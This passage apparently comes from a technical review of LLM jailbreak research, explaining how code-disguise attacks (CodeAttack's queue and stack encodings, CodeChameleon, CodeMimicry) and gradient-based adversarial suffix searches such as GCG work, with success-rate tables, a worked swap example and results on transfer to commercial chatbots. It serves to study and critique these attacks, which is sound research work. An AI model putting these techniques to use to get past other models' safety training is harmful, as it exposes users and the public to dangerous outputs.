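Ren and colleagues used the list as a queue, from which a program takes the words in the order they went in. They also tried a stack, where the last word in comes out first, so the attacker has to enter the words backwards, starting with "recipe" and ending with "Give".

The second part is a decoding task. The model has to work out how to write a function in the program that turns the stored words back into a sentence, which recovers the request. The third part is an output structure, an empty container for the steps of the answer. Filling it in looks like routine programming, but whatever the model puts there is the answer to the original request.

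The same template works for any request, so the attacker only has to change the contents. The researchers tested it on eight models with all 520 AdvBench behaviours, making one attempt per request at temperature zero. They extracted the text from the output structure and had GPT-4 judge whether it was harmful. In a check against human judges, GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict 95% of the time.

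| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The average given here for the stack encoding is the one printed in the paper, although the individual figures average 77.4%. The paper also reports that CodeAttack gets past the safety training of every model more than 80% of the time. That is true, to within about a point, only if the attacker uses the best of the three encodings for each model. With the stack alone, the success rate on Llama-2-7B was 54%.

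These numbers were very high for the time. None of the earlier attacks in the paper's comparison, which included GCG and CipherChat, exceeded 4% against Claude-2. The comparison used a variant of CipherChat that relies on role play and examples in ordinary language instead of an actual cipher. This variant averaged 9% across the eight models.

### Is distance from ordinary language the reason?

Ren and colleagues explain the rise in attack success rate from string to queue to stack by mismatched generalisation: the less a prompt resembles ordinary language, the less safety training should affect the reply. The results for GPT-4 and Claude-2 fit this explanation well. For the November version of GPT-4, the rate rose from 12% to 32% to 81% when only the way the program stored the words changed.

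The other five models don't fit nearly as well. With GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama-70B, the string version succeeded at least 89% of the time, even though it contains the complete request in plain English between quotation marks. Breaking the sentence up made no difference or made the attack slightly less successful. For these models, putting the request inside a program was enough. The two Llama-2 models were much more vulnerable to the queue version than to the string version, but less vulnerable to the stack version than to the queue.

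The steady rise in the average came mostly from different models at each step. About three quarters of the net increase from string to queue came from the two Llama-2 models. The increase from queue to stack came entirely from the two versions of GPT-4 and from Claude-2, whose rates rose by 48 to 52 percentage points each while the rates for all the other models fell.

Ren and colleagues plausibly attribute the losses to the smaller models' trouble with the stack. These models tended to take the first word of the query as the whole task, so they didn't answer the actual query. Llama-2-7B's fall from 88% to 54% is therefore a fall in $u$, and shouldn't reassure anyone about its safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to read Base64 follows the same pattern.

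Another problem is that nobody measured the distance. The researchers ranked the encodings by how they look to a person, which seems reasonable for string, queue and stack. But they also suggest that a cipher may be less unusual to a model than it looks, because it carries much the same meaning as the original text. If encodings are called distant when they work and close when they fail, no result could disprove the explanation. Distance also isn't always necessary, since the rewordings in *Intent Laundering* worked in ordinary English.

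The results for programming languages raise similar doubts. The researchers compared three languages on 50 requests from AdvBench, with each request stored as a string.

| Model | Python | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-2 | 24% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 16% | 40% |
| Claude-1 | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 90% | 92% |

Ren and colleagues attribute Claude-2's rise from 24% to 74% to Go's much smaller share of the code that models learn from. But they also describe C++ as popular, and switching from Python to C++ had already taken Claude-2 to 72%. Go added only two more points, or one request out of 50. Their explanation fits GPT-4 better, because C++ made little difference there and Go made a large one. On Claude-2, something about Python seems to have made refusal more likely. Perhaps the model's safety training included harmful requests in Python, but only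 Anthropic could check that.

### The tendency to complete code

Another explanation the paper offers is that learning from code gives models a strong tendency to finish any program they see. This is closer to competing objectives, since the model may recognise the request and still complete the program rather than refuse.

To test this, the researchers put a harmless sorting algorithm, which did not hide the request any further, in front of the attack. On the same 50 requests, stored as a list, the success rate rose from 32% to 42% with GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% with Claude-2. The rate stayed at zero when they put the same algorithm in front of requests in plain English, so adding code to a prompt isn't enough by itself.

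This is decent evidence for the second explanation, but the numbers are small. The increase for GPT-4 is five requests. Extra material of any kind might also distract the model. Wei and colleagues had found that burying a request among unrelated instructions succeeded on 44% of their prompts with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3. Testing CodeAttack with an equally long passage of harmless prose in front of it would help separate the two possibilities.

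Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Ren and colleagues replaced the decoding function with comments (notes in ordinary language inside the program) that told the model to put the words together. With the request stored as a string, the success rate fell from 92% to 60% on Claude-1, from 24% to 2% on Claude-2, and from 12% to 2% on GPT-4, but rose from 90% to 94% on GPT-3.5. Replacing the output structure with comments lowered the rate on all four models, with the largest drop on Claude-1, from 92% to 42%.

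In the failed attempts, Claude-1 tended to add ethical steps to its answer, while GPT-4 and Claude-2 often replaced the request with a harmless one and completed the program for that. In one case, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic became a request for a list of healthy eating habits. The models had processed the original request and still finished the code, which is hard to explain if the only problem is that they fail to detect harm in an unfamiliar format.

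The results for CodeLlama-70B, which Meta made by training Llama-2-70B further on code, may be another sign of this tendency. The string version of the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CodeLlama-70B, compared with 40% on Llama-2-70B. But further training on any kind of data can weaken refusals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training on code.

I think both explanations hold, but for different models. Unfamiliar encoding made the big difference for GPT-4 and Claude-2, while an unfinished program was enough for GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama-70B.

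### What happened to these attacks on later models

In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) tested a new attack of their own and reran several of the older ones, using 50 AdvBench requests and eight models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 chat scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

| Model | CipherChat | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry, up to five attempts |
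|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 36% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 chat | 22% | 6% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 4% | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 20% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 62% | 48% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 44% | 80% | 98% |
| Average | 14.75% | 28.25% | 85% | 96.25% |

CodeAttack's average success rate had fallen to 28.25%, from 78% with the stack in 2024, and it hardly worked on GPT-5 chat or Claude Sonnet 4. These models are much better at code than GPT-4 was in 2023, so they could presumably read the disguised requests. The decline must come mainly from a higher $r$, meaning that they recognised the request and refused it.

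It is harder to say how large the decline was, because success rates vary so much between studies. Xu and colleagues also tested CodeAttack, which they called CodeAttacker, and it succeeded about 54% of the time on average across their ten models. On GPT-3.5, by then an old model, they measured 49.5%, whereas Ren and colleagues had reported at least 84%. Part of the apparent decline could therefore come from different requests and stricter judging. Results differ even on the same model and benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench, Xu and colleagues got 40% with CodeAttack and 42.5% with CipherChat, while Liang and colleagues got 17% and zero, respectively.

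Xu and colleagues also looked at how evenly an attack's success is spread across models. They add up the attack's success rates on all $N$ models and work out each model's share of that total. If $s_i$ is the share of model $i$, their index is

$$\text{CIPA}=s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots+s_N^2$$

The measure equals 1 if the attack works on only one model and $1/N$ if it works equally well on all $N$ models, or 0.10 for ten models. CodeAttack scored 0.11, the joint lowest of the 13 attacks, and CipherChat scored 0.16. CodeAttack also used the fewest tokens. On Llama-3-8B it used about 890 per attack, while the method that used the most, which refines its prompts over many rounds, used about 444,000. An attack that uses so few tokens remains attractive even at a modest success rate, since someone can easily try it on many models and requests.

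CodeChameleon should worry developers because it averaged 85% on the newer models, even though it dates from the same year as CodeAttack and also uses a fixed template. Liang and colleagues suggest that fixed templates are easy to recognise and block. That may be what happened to CodeAttack, but it doesn't explain why CodeChameleon still works. It seems more likely that the newer safety training covers some kinds of code disguise and not others. CodeChameleon scored lower on Llama 3.1 70B (48%) and on a sample of 70 HarmBench behaviours (an average of about 71%).

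CodeMimicry, the new method, had the highest average at 96.25%. The comparison may favor it because the people who ran the tests also designed CodeMimicry and gave it up to five attempts per request. They don't state how many attempts the fixed templates had. CodeMimicry succeeded on the first attempt 75.5% of the time, which is below CodeChameleon's overall rate. A second attempt raised CodeMimicry's rate to 88.2%, and the remaining three added another eight points. It seems at least competitive with CodeChameleon and more consistent across models, since its lowest rate on AdvBench was 90%. On the HarmBench sample it averaged 96.07%, although its rate on Claude Sonnet 4 was 74%.

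The judging looks sound by the standards of the field. Liang and colleagues compared GPT-5 chat's verdicts with those of four human experts on 300 replies and found 90% agreement on average. They also checked whether the code in the successful replies would run, and 97.1% of it did, which shows that the models were writing proper programs and not gibberish that the judge had misclassified. But the test doesn't establish that the programs or the text inside them would help anyone do harm, because a program can run even if the advice it prints is bad.

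Reasoning before answering did not protect the one small reasoning model in the study, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The attack succeeded against it 92% of the time.

Programming language had mattered a lot for Claude-2, but it made almost no difference to CodeMimicry's success rate on Llama 3.3 70B, which was 98% in Python, Julia and Java, and 96% in Go. A moderate effect would be hard to see, though, with up to five attempts allowed and rates this close to the maximum. Attacks took an average of 1.18 attempts in Python and 1.58 in Go, so the most common language was slightly easier to attack with on this model, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues had found.

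## How a computer searches for a string that produces a yes

A person can write a code disguise by thinking about what a model has learned to read, but nobody knows how to write an adversarial suffix that way, so a program has to find one by trial. The program starts with filler text and changes one token at a time, looking for changes that lower the loss. The main difficulty is choosing which changes to try.

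### Why text is harder to search than images

Researchers had solved a similar problem for images years earlier. An image is a grid of numbers, and a program can raise or lower each number by a tiny amount. If the attacker has the model's weights, a backward pass (a calculation that runs from the model's output back to its input) gives the gradient, which shows how a small change in each number would affect the loss. The program shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that this doesn't work directly on text, because a token can't change by a small amount. For example, a user can't type a token that is halfway between "pancake" and "syrup".

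Testing every string is impossible. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, an account of GCG for general readers, put the vocabulary of models like Llama at about 32,000 tokens. The number of possible 20-token suffixes is then

$$32{,}000^{20}\approx 1.3\times 10^{90}$$

A computer that had tested a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have got through about $4\times 10^{26}$ of them.

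Text does become continuous inside the model. The first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, and everything after that is a smooth calculation. An attacker with the weights can adjust the embeddings directly, as if they were pixels, and Zou and colleagues found such attacks easy to construct. But the adjusted embeddings usually don't correspond to any real tokens, and a public chatbot accepts only text. Swapping each one for the nearest real token doesn't solve the problem. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which this swap badly damaged prompts that had worked well as embeddings.

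### What earlier searches contributed

Most parts of GCG come from research unrelated to chatbots. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for the fewest character changes that would fool a program that sorted news articles into four topics. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved an article about Soweto from world news to science and technology.

The obvious method is to try every character in every position and run the classifier each time. HotFlip estimates the effect of all these changes from one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model, and one backward pass. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the character that is there and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. A real one-hot vector can't contain fractions, but the calculation treats its entries as if they could vary smoothly, so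 the gradient includes a number for every character that could have been there. The estimated effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ is

$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss and $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the entries for the two characters. HotFlip looks for the largest increase, because it wants the classifier to be wrong, while a jailbreak search looks for the largest decrease. On average, HotFlip needed to change 4.18% of an article's characters to fool the classifier.

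Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence that would work in front of any input by averaging the gradient over a batch of examples. Their program kept several candidates for each position, worked through the positions from left to right and scored the combinations by their actual loss instead of relying on the gradient estimate alone. It found three unrelated words that cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of each review.

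*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the closest relative of GCG, a program for finding out what language models had already learned, without training them further. It was not designed as an attack. The program added tokens to an input, such as a film review, so that the model would fill in a blank with a word that showed whether the review was positive. At each step, it took one of the added tokens, used the gradient to list the most promising replacements and ran the model on each to see which was best. The resulting prompts looked like nonsense, but they raised the accuracy of one model, RoBERTa, from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt to 91.4%.

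Two other methods replace the text with continuous values during the search and convert them back to text at the end. In GBDA, the method of Guo and colleagues, each position holds a set of probabilities over the vocabulary. The model receives an average of the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. The program adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, then samples text from them. GBDA cut the accuracy of one news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%.

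PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, keeps an adjustable embedding for each position but calculates the gradient at the nearest real token. Small adjustments can build up over many steps until a different token becomes the nearest. PEZ was mainly used to find short prompts for image generators, and its eight-token prompts worked nearly as well as the roughly 77-token prompts from another tool.

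An attack on a text classifier has to leave the correct answer unchanged. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review may change the classifier's verdict, but the new verdict is correct, so the classifier hasn't been fooled. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words and required the sentence to keep its meaning, they could fool a classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had got right. A jailbreak doesn't have this restriction and can add any gibberish, because no suffix makes a harmful answer acceptable. Zou and colleagues suggest that thinking in terms of the restriction may be one reason nobody had built a reliable attack on chatbots.

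### The failure of these searches on chatbots

Allowing gibberish was not enough by itself. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make chat models produce a toxic word or phrase by adding up to 30 tokens of any kind to a harmless conversation. They tested GBDA and a stronger search, ARCA, which comes from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) and cycles through the tokens, updating one at a time.

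When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, and 61% on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to be safe. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA whose further training discouraged toxic replies, it succeeded only 8% of the time. GBDA's rates on the same models were 16%, 10% and 1%. The chat format was part of the difficulty, because the attacker can't change the control tokens between the user's message and the reply.

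The low rates on Vicuna could mean either that its training had made it robust or that the searches were too weak to find inputs that would work. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that they knew had a solution. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but if the text before the name contains an opening bracket, it may close the bracket instead. The researchers used brute force to find continuations of this kind with a probability of about one in a million, and then tested whether the searches could find text that would produce them.

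ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because these searches miss so many known solutions, their failure to find a string doesn't show that a model is safe. The tests used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, but there is little reason to expect the searches to do better on a harder target.

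But when the same team attacked four open models that accept images as well as text, a specially adjusted image produced the toxic output every time. These models convert an image into embeddings before the language model processes it, so the experiment showed that some embeddings could override the training. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text that did the same. GCG, which Carlini and Nasr wrote with four others, appeared the following month.

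### How GCG chooses a swap

GCG begins with a suffix of filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, and improves it one token at a time. It first runs the model on the request, the suffix and the target opening, and calculates the loss. One backward pass then gives a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write this number as

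$$g_{v,i}=\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot\mathbf{e}_v$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of the token now at position $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the embedding of a possible replacement $v$. At any one position, a more negative number means a larger predicted fall in the loss.

For each position in the suffix, the program shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative numbers. It then makes 512 copies of the suffix and changes one token in each, choosing the position at random and the replacement at random from that position's shortlist.

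Next, the program runs the model on all 512 copies and calculates the actual loss for each. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the program calculates a new gradient and starts again. Zou and colleagues ran 500 of these steps. The search is greedy because it takes the best swap it finds at each step without considering later steps. In the published algorithm, the program doesn't compare the winning copy with the suffix it replaces, so the loss rises if all 512 copies are worse. That may help the search escape from a suffix that no single swap would improve.

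### A small example

In the example of the chatbot that refuses questions about pancakes, the target is "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". The suffix has three tokens and the vocabulary has only five ("please", "syrup", "now", "the" and "!"), so there are 125 possible suffixes. The search starts from "! ! !", where the loss is 4.0, so the probability of the target is about 1.8%.

There are 12 possible single swaps, because each of the three positions has four alternatives to "!". The gradient estimates the effect of all 12 on the loss at once. For example, at position 2 the gradient's entry is −0.6 for "please" and 0.3 for "!", so replacing "!" with "please" should change the loss by −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9. The full set of invented estimates is below.

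| Replacement | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| syrup | −1.6 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| now | +0.2 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| the | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

If the program shortlists the best two replacements at each position, it has six candidates. It draws four of them at random and runs the model on each.

| Swap | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
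| syrup at position 1 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| now at position 3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| please at position 2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| syrup at position 3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The swap predicted to work best actually raises the loss from 4.0 to 4.3. A program that relied on the gradient alone would have made that swap. GCG instead keeps "please" at position 2, the swap with the third-best prediction. The suffix is now "! please !", and the probability of the target has risen to about 6.1%.

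The program must then compute a new gradient, because each token's effect depends on the others. For example, "syrup" was a bad choice for position 1 next to two exclamation marks, but it might be a good one next to "please".

### Why the gradient only makes a shortlist

The gradient describes what happens very close to the current token, but a swap is a jump to a different one. The estimated change in the loss, $\Delta\mathcal{L}$, assumes a straight line all the way:

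$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_i)\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$$

The real loss follows a curve, so the estimate tends to get worse as the jump gets longer. Xu and colleagues point out that the formula also favours long jumps. The product depends on both the jump's direction and its length, so a distant token can rank above a closer one in a better direction.

Measurements suggest that the estimates are very poor. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their ranking by actual loss, using a measure that equals 1 when two rankings match and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. Over 640 samples, the agreement was 0.044. It rose to 0.285 when the ranking penalised distant tokens, which supports the idea that long jumps are part of the problem. The agreement was still low, though, so long jumps are probably not the only cause.

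*ADAPT* (2026) reports a similar result from a different task, in which the goal is to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Among the swaps GCG tried that lowered the loss, those with the best gradient scores were hardly more common than those with worse scores. However, GCG tries only swaps that the gradient has already shortlisted. When the researchers chose candidates without using the gradient, the tokens it ranked highest accounted for a disproportionate share of the improvements. The gradient seems accurate enough to shortlist swaps but too weak to choose among them.

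GCG can work with a guide this weak because the exact check corrects its mistakes. A bad swap on the shortlist wastes one run of the model, and it gets into the suffix only if every other swap in the batch is worse. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this correction to skip the backward pass. It predicts the gradient from the model's forward pass and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged, on the grounds that the prediction needn't be exact if the actual loss decides the final choice.

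### What a search costs

With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps at every step. Shortlisting 256 tokens per position leaves 5,120 of them, or 0.8%. The program checks 512, a tenth of the shortlist. Over 500 steps, that comes to

$$500\times 512=256{,}000$$

checks, plus 500 backward passes. The checks account for most of the computing time.

Checking every possible swap would take 640,000 runs of the model for one step and 320 million for 500 steps, 1,250 times as many as GCG needs. A whole GCG search therefore takes less than half as many runs as one exhaustive step. Zou and colleagues found that exhaustive greedy searches typically perform well but are impractical in most settings, so the main benefit of the gradient is that it reduces the number of runs.

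The search covers a negligible part of the $10^{90}$ possible suffixes and is not guaranteed to find the best one, but the attacker needs only a suffix that makes the target opening likely enough. GCG's success suggests that there are a great many of these.

### Results on two open models

Zou and colleagues tested the search on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models from 2023. They used the first 100 harmful strings and the first 100 harmful behaviours in AdvBench, and ran a separate search for each. The 20 tokens were the user's whole message in the searches for strings, and a suffix to the request in the searches for behaviours.

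| Method | Vicuna, exact strings | Vicuna, behaviours | Llama-2, exact strings | Llama-2, behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

In one place, the paper's text gives 55% instead of 57% for exact strings on Llama-2. More recent figures for behaviours are close to the originals. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu and colleagues list GCG at 98% on a later version of Vicuna-7B and 54% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. All of these figures depend on what counts as a success. Zhu and colleagues applied a stricter standard in 2024 and found that most of the GCG attacks they ran on four open models failed.

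GBDA and PEZ produced none of the exact strings, even though each ran 16 searches per target and kept the best result. Both work with mixtures or adjustable embeddings that must eventually be converted to real tokens, and a small change in an embedding can greatly change the reply. Both had done well on their original tasks, where small errors mattered less. An image generator can still produce a similar picture from a slightly wrong prompt, but an exact string fails if one token is wrong.

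The difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is also clearest on the exact strings, where the gaps of 63 and 54 percentage points are far too large to be due to chance. On the behaviours, AutoPrompt already succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna, so a better search could add little. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 11 more behaviours out of 100, but chance could explain part of that difference.

### Why it helps to consider every position

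AutoPrompt and GCG are almost the same. Both use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then check them by running the model. But AutoPrompt chooses which position to change before considering replacements, while GCG spreads its checks over all 20 positions. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of checks per step and describe the effect of this one difference as surprisingly large.

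The likely reason is that good swaps are unevenly distributed. At a given step, most positions may have no swap that lowers the loss, perhaps because the token there is already helping. If AutoPrompt picks one of these positions, it wastes the step. In the pancake example, a program that chose position 3 in advance could have lowered the loss to 3.5 with "now", but would never have tried "please" at position 2, which lowered it to 2.8.

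Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that only three of the 20 positions have any swap that lowers the loss, and that one in 20 of the shortlisted tokens at those three positions would do so. If AutoPrompt chooses its position at random, it has a 15% chance of choosing a useful one. GCG makes about 77 of its 512 checks at the three useful positions, and its chance of finding at least one improvement is

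$$1-0.95^{77}\approx 0.98$$

Over 500 steps, GCG would then improve the suffix about 490 times and AutoPrompt about 75 times. In a real search, the number of useful positions changes as the suffix improves, but GCG's advantage should be greatest late in the search, when good swaps are rare. This would explain why the gap was so much wider on exact strings than on behaviours. To reproduce an exact text, the search has to keep improving long after an affirmative opening would have been likely enough.

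The settings may have exaggerated the gap. With 256 shortlisted tokens and one position, AutoPrompt has at most 256 different swaps to try, so at least half of its 512 checks must be repeats. A longer shortlist would have given it more swaps to try, but only at the same position.

HotFlip had already compared swaps at every position in the text, but it relied on the gradient to choose between them. AutoPrompt tested its candidates by running the model on them, but only at one position. GCG considers every position and tests its candidates on the model. Zou and colleagues thought a version of ARCA that considered every position might do even better, but they kept the simpler method.

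## Faster searches, and strings that carry over to other models

The GCG search described so far takes 256,000 checks and produces a string for one request on one model. An attacker with a hundred requests would have to run it a hundred times and would need the target model's weights. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried to get around both limits. They searched for a universal string, one that works unchanged on many requests, and then tested whether it would transfer to chatbots whose weights they didn't have.

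### One string for many requests

The search itself hardly changes. Each training request has its own target opening and therefore its own loss. The program adds up the losses and looks for the string $s$ with the smallest total:

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_{k,j}(x_j\oplus s)$$

Here $x_j\oplus s$ is request $j$ followed by the string, and $\mathcal{L}_{k,j}$ is the loss for that request on model $k$. There are $m$ requests and $K$ models.

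Suppose requests for a pancake recipe and a waffle recipe each have a loss of 3.0. One swap lowers the pancake loss to 1.0 but raises the waffle loss to 3.4, for a total of 4.4. Another lowers both to 2.0, for a total of 4.0. A search on the pancake request alone would choose the first swap, but a universal search would choose the second because its total is lower.

The program also adds up the gradients to make its shortlist, first limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the string works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than fitting every request from the start. One search can use several models if they have the same vocabulary, because their gradients then have entries for the same tokens. The finished string is ordinary text, so an attacker can type it into any chatbot.

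Zou and colleagues fitted one string to 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 88% of the 25 and 84% of the 100. On Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 100% and 98%. AutoPrompt's string succeeded on only 35% of the 100 with Llama-2.

Separate searches for each request had succeeded only 56% of the time on Llama-2, so the shared string, surprisingly, did better on unseen requests than tailored strings did on the requests they were made for. One possible reason is that a string for a single request can lower the loss by making one particular sentence more likely, while a string for 25 requests has to weaken refusal more generally. The amount of computation may also matter. Each check in the universal search can involve all 25 requests, so finding the shared string may take up to 6.4 million runs of the model.

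A string doesn't need 25 training requests to be universal, though. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that GCG strings made for a single request on a single model often work on many other requests and on other models. The best of 50 strings made on Llama-2 succeeded on 92% of the harmful requests. Some strings in the same set reached 86% on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A typical string may do much worse than these best results, but an attacker can also make 50 strings and keep the best.

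The 84% for Llama-2 has not held up on other tests. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported a 19.5% success rate for the multi-request version of GCG on the 7B Llama-2 chat model. They used HarmBench's requests and automatic classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues used AdvBench and counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success. Universal strings clearly exist for this model, but their measured success rate depends heavily on the requests and the judge.

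### Transfer to the chatbots of 2023

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues made three strings. Two came from separate runs on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and the third from a run that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then sent 388 new requests to five commercial models.

| String | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
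| Made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with any of these | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker tries each request four times, once with each of the three short strings and once with the joined one. PaLM-2's replies varied between runs, so the researchers drew eight for each try and counted a success if any of them complied, which made the test even stricter for PaLM-2. The 2.1% for Claude 2 is eight of 388 requests. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures, with 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place and "up to 84%" for the two models in another.

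Zou and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's chat interface had a filter that stopped some requests before they reached Claude 2, which may partly explain the low rate on that model. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

More searching didn't always help. During the run on all four open models, the loss fell steeply in the first half and then flattened out, while success on the commercial models rose in the first half and declined in the second. The decline is a result of overfitting, in which the string kept adapting to peculiarities of the models it was made on and became less effective on others. The loss never started to rise, so an attacker couldn't use it to tell when the decline began. Zou and colleagues kept the string with the lowest loss from each 500-step run, so their table may understate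 how well the strings could work.

They also suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's replies, which makes Vicuna a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers who attack image classifiers have long known that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. If they were right about GPT-3.5, the low rate on Claude 2 is less reassuring, because none of the strings in the table were made on a copy of Claude.

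The evidence for the guess is thin. It predicts that a string made on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs would work especially well on Claude. Such a string had the highest average success on the commercial models, but an average can't show whether it did especially well on Claude. The PaLM-2 results also count against the guess, because a string made on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on more than a third of the requests there, even if the eight replies per request helped. Zou and colleagues thought that models trained on similar text might simply share some of these weaknesses.

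### What makes a string carry over

Two years later, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues published a much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). For each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, which produced 10,000 strings per model. They then tried each string on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 results per model.

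Strings worked better on requests similar to the one they were made for, as a request for a waffle recipe is to one for a pancake recipe. But similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model, and some strings failed on their own request while working on others.

The best predictor overall was how far a string pushes the model's internal state away from its refusal direction, which is the difference between the average internal state after harmful requests and after harmless ones. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the state after the plain request, $\mathbf{a}_s$ is the state after the request with the string, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the refusal direction, then

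$$\text{push}=\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{a}_s\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

Push was the strongest predictor on three of the models, but on Vicuna the position of the plain request along the refusal direction mattered more. The effect of push was weakest on Llama 3.2, where an increase of one standard deviation still multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9 when the other measures were at their averages.

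Ball and colleagues also tested whether push causes transfer, by changing GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to favour strings with more push. The success rate on a set of 40,000 pairs of requests and strings rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but fell below 1.4% when they gave push too much weight. So push does seem to cause transfer, but optimising for it directly helped this attack only a little.

Strings made on Llama 3.2 worked on the less resistant Qwen2.5 much more often than the reverse. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found large differences of the same kind among five open models of about 7 billion parameters, counting a success if the string worked when placed either before or after the request. Strings made on the other four models succeeded on Vicuna 52% to 73% of the time, but at most 5% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 1% on Llama-2. The receiving model evidently matters more than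 the model the string was made on.

The type of safety training may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meade and colleagues, which found that models trained on human preferences resist transferred strings better than models trained only to imitate example replies. Llama-2's chat version was trained on human preferences, and Vicuna was not.

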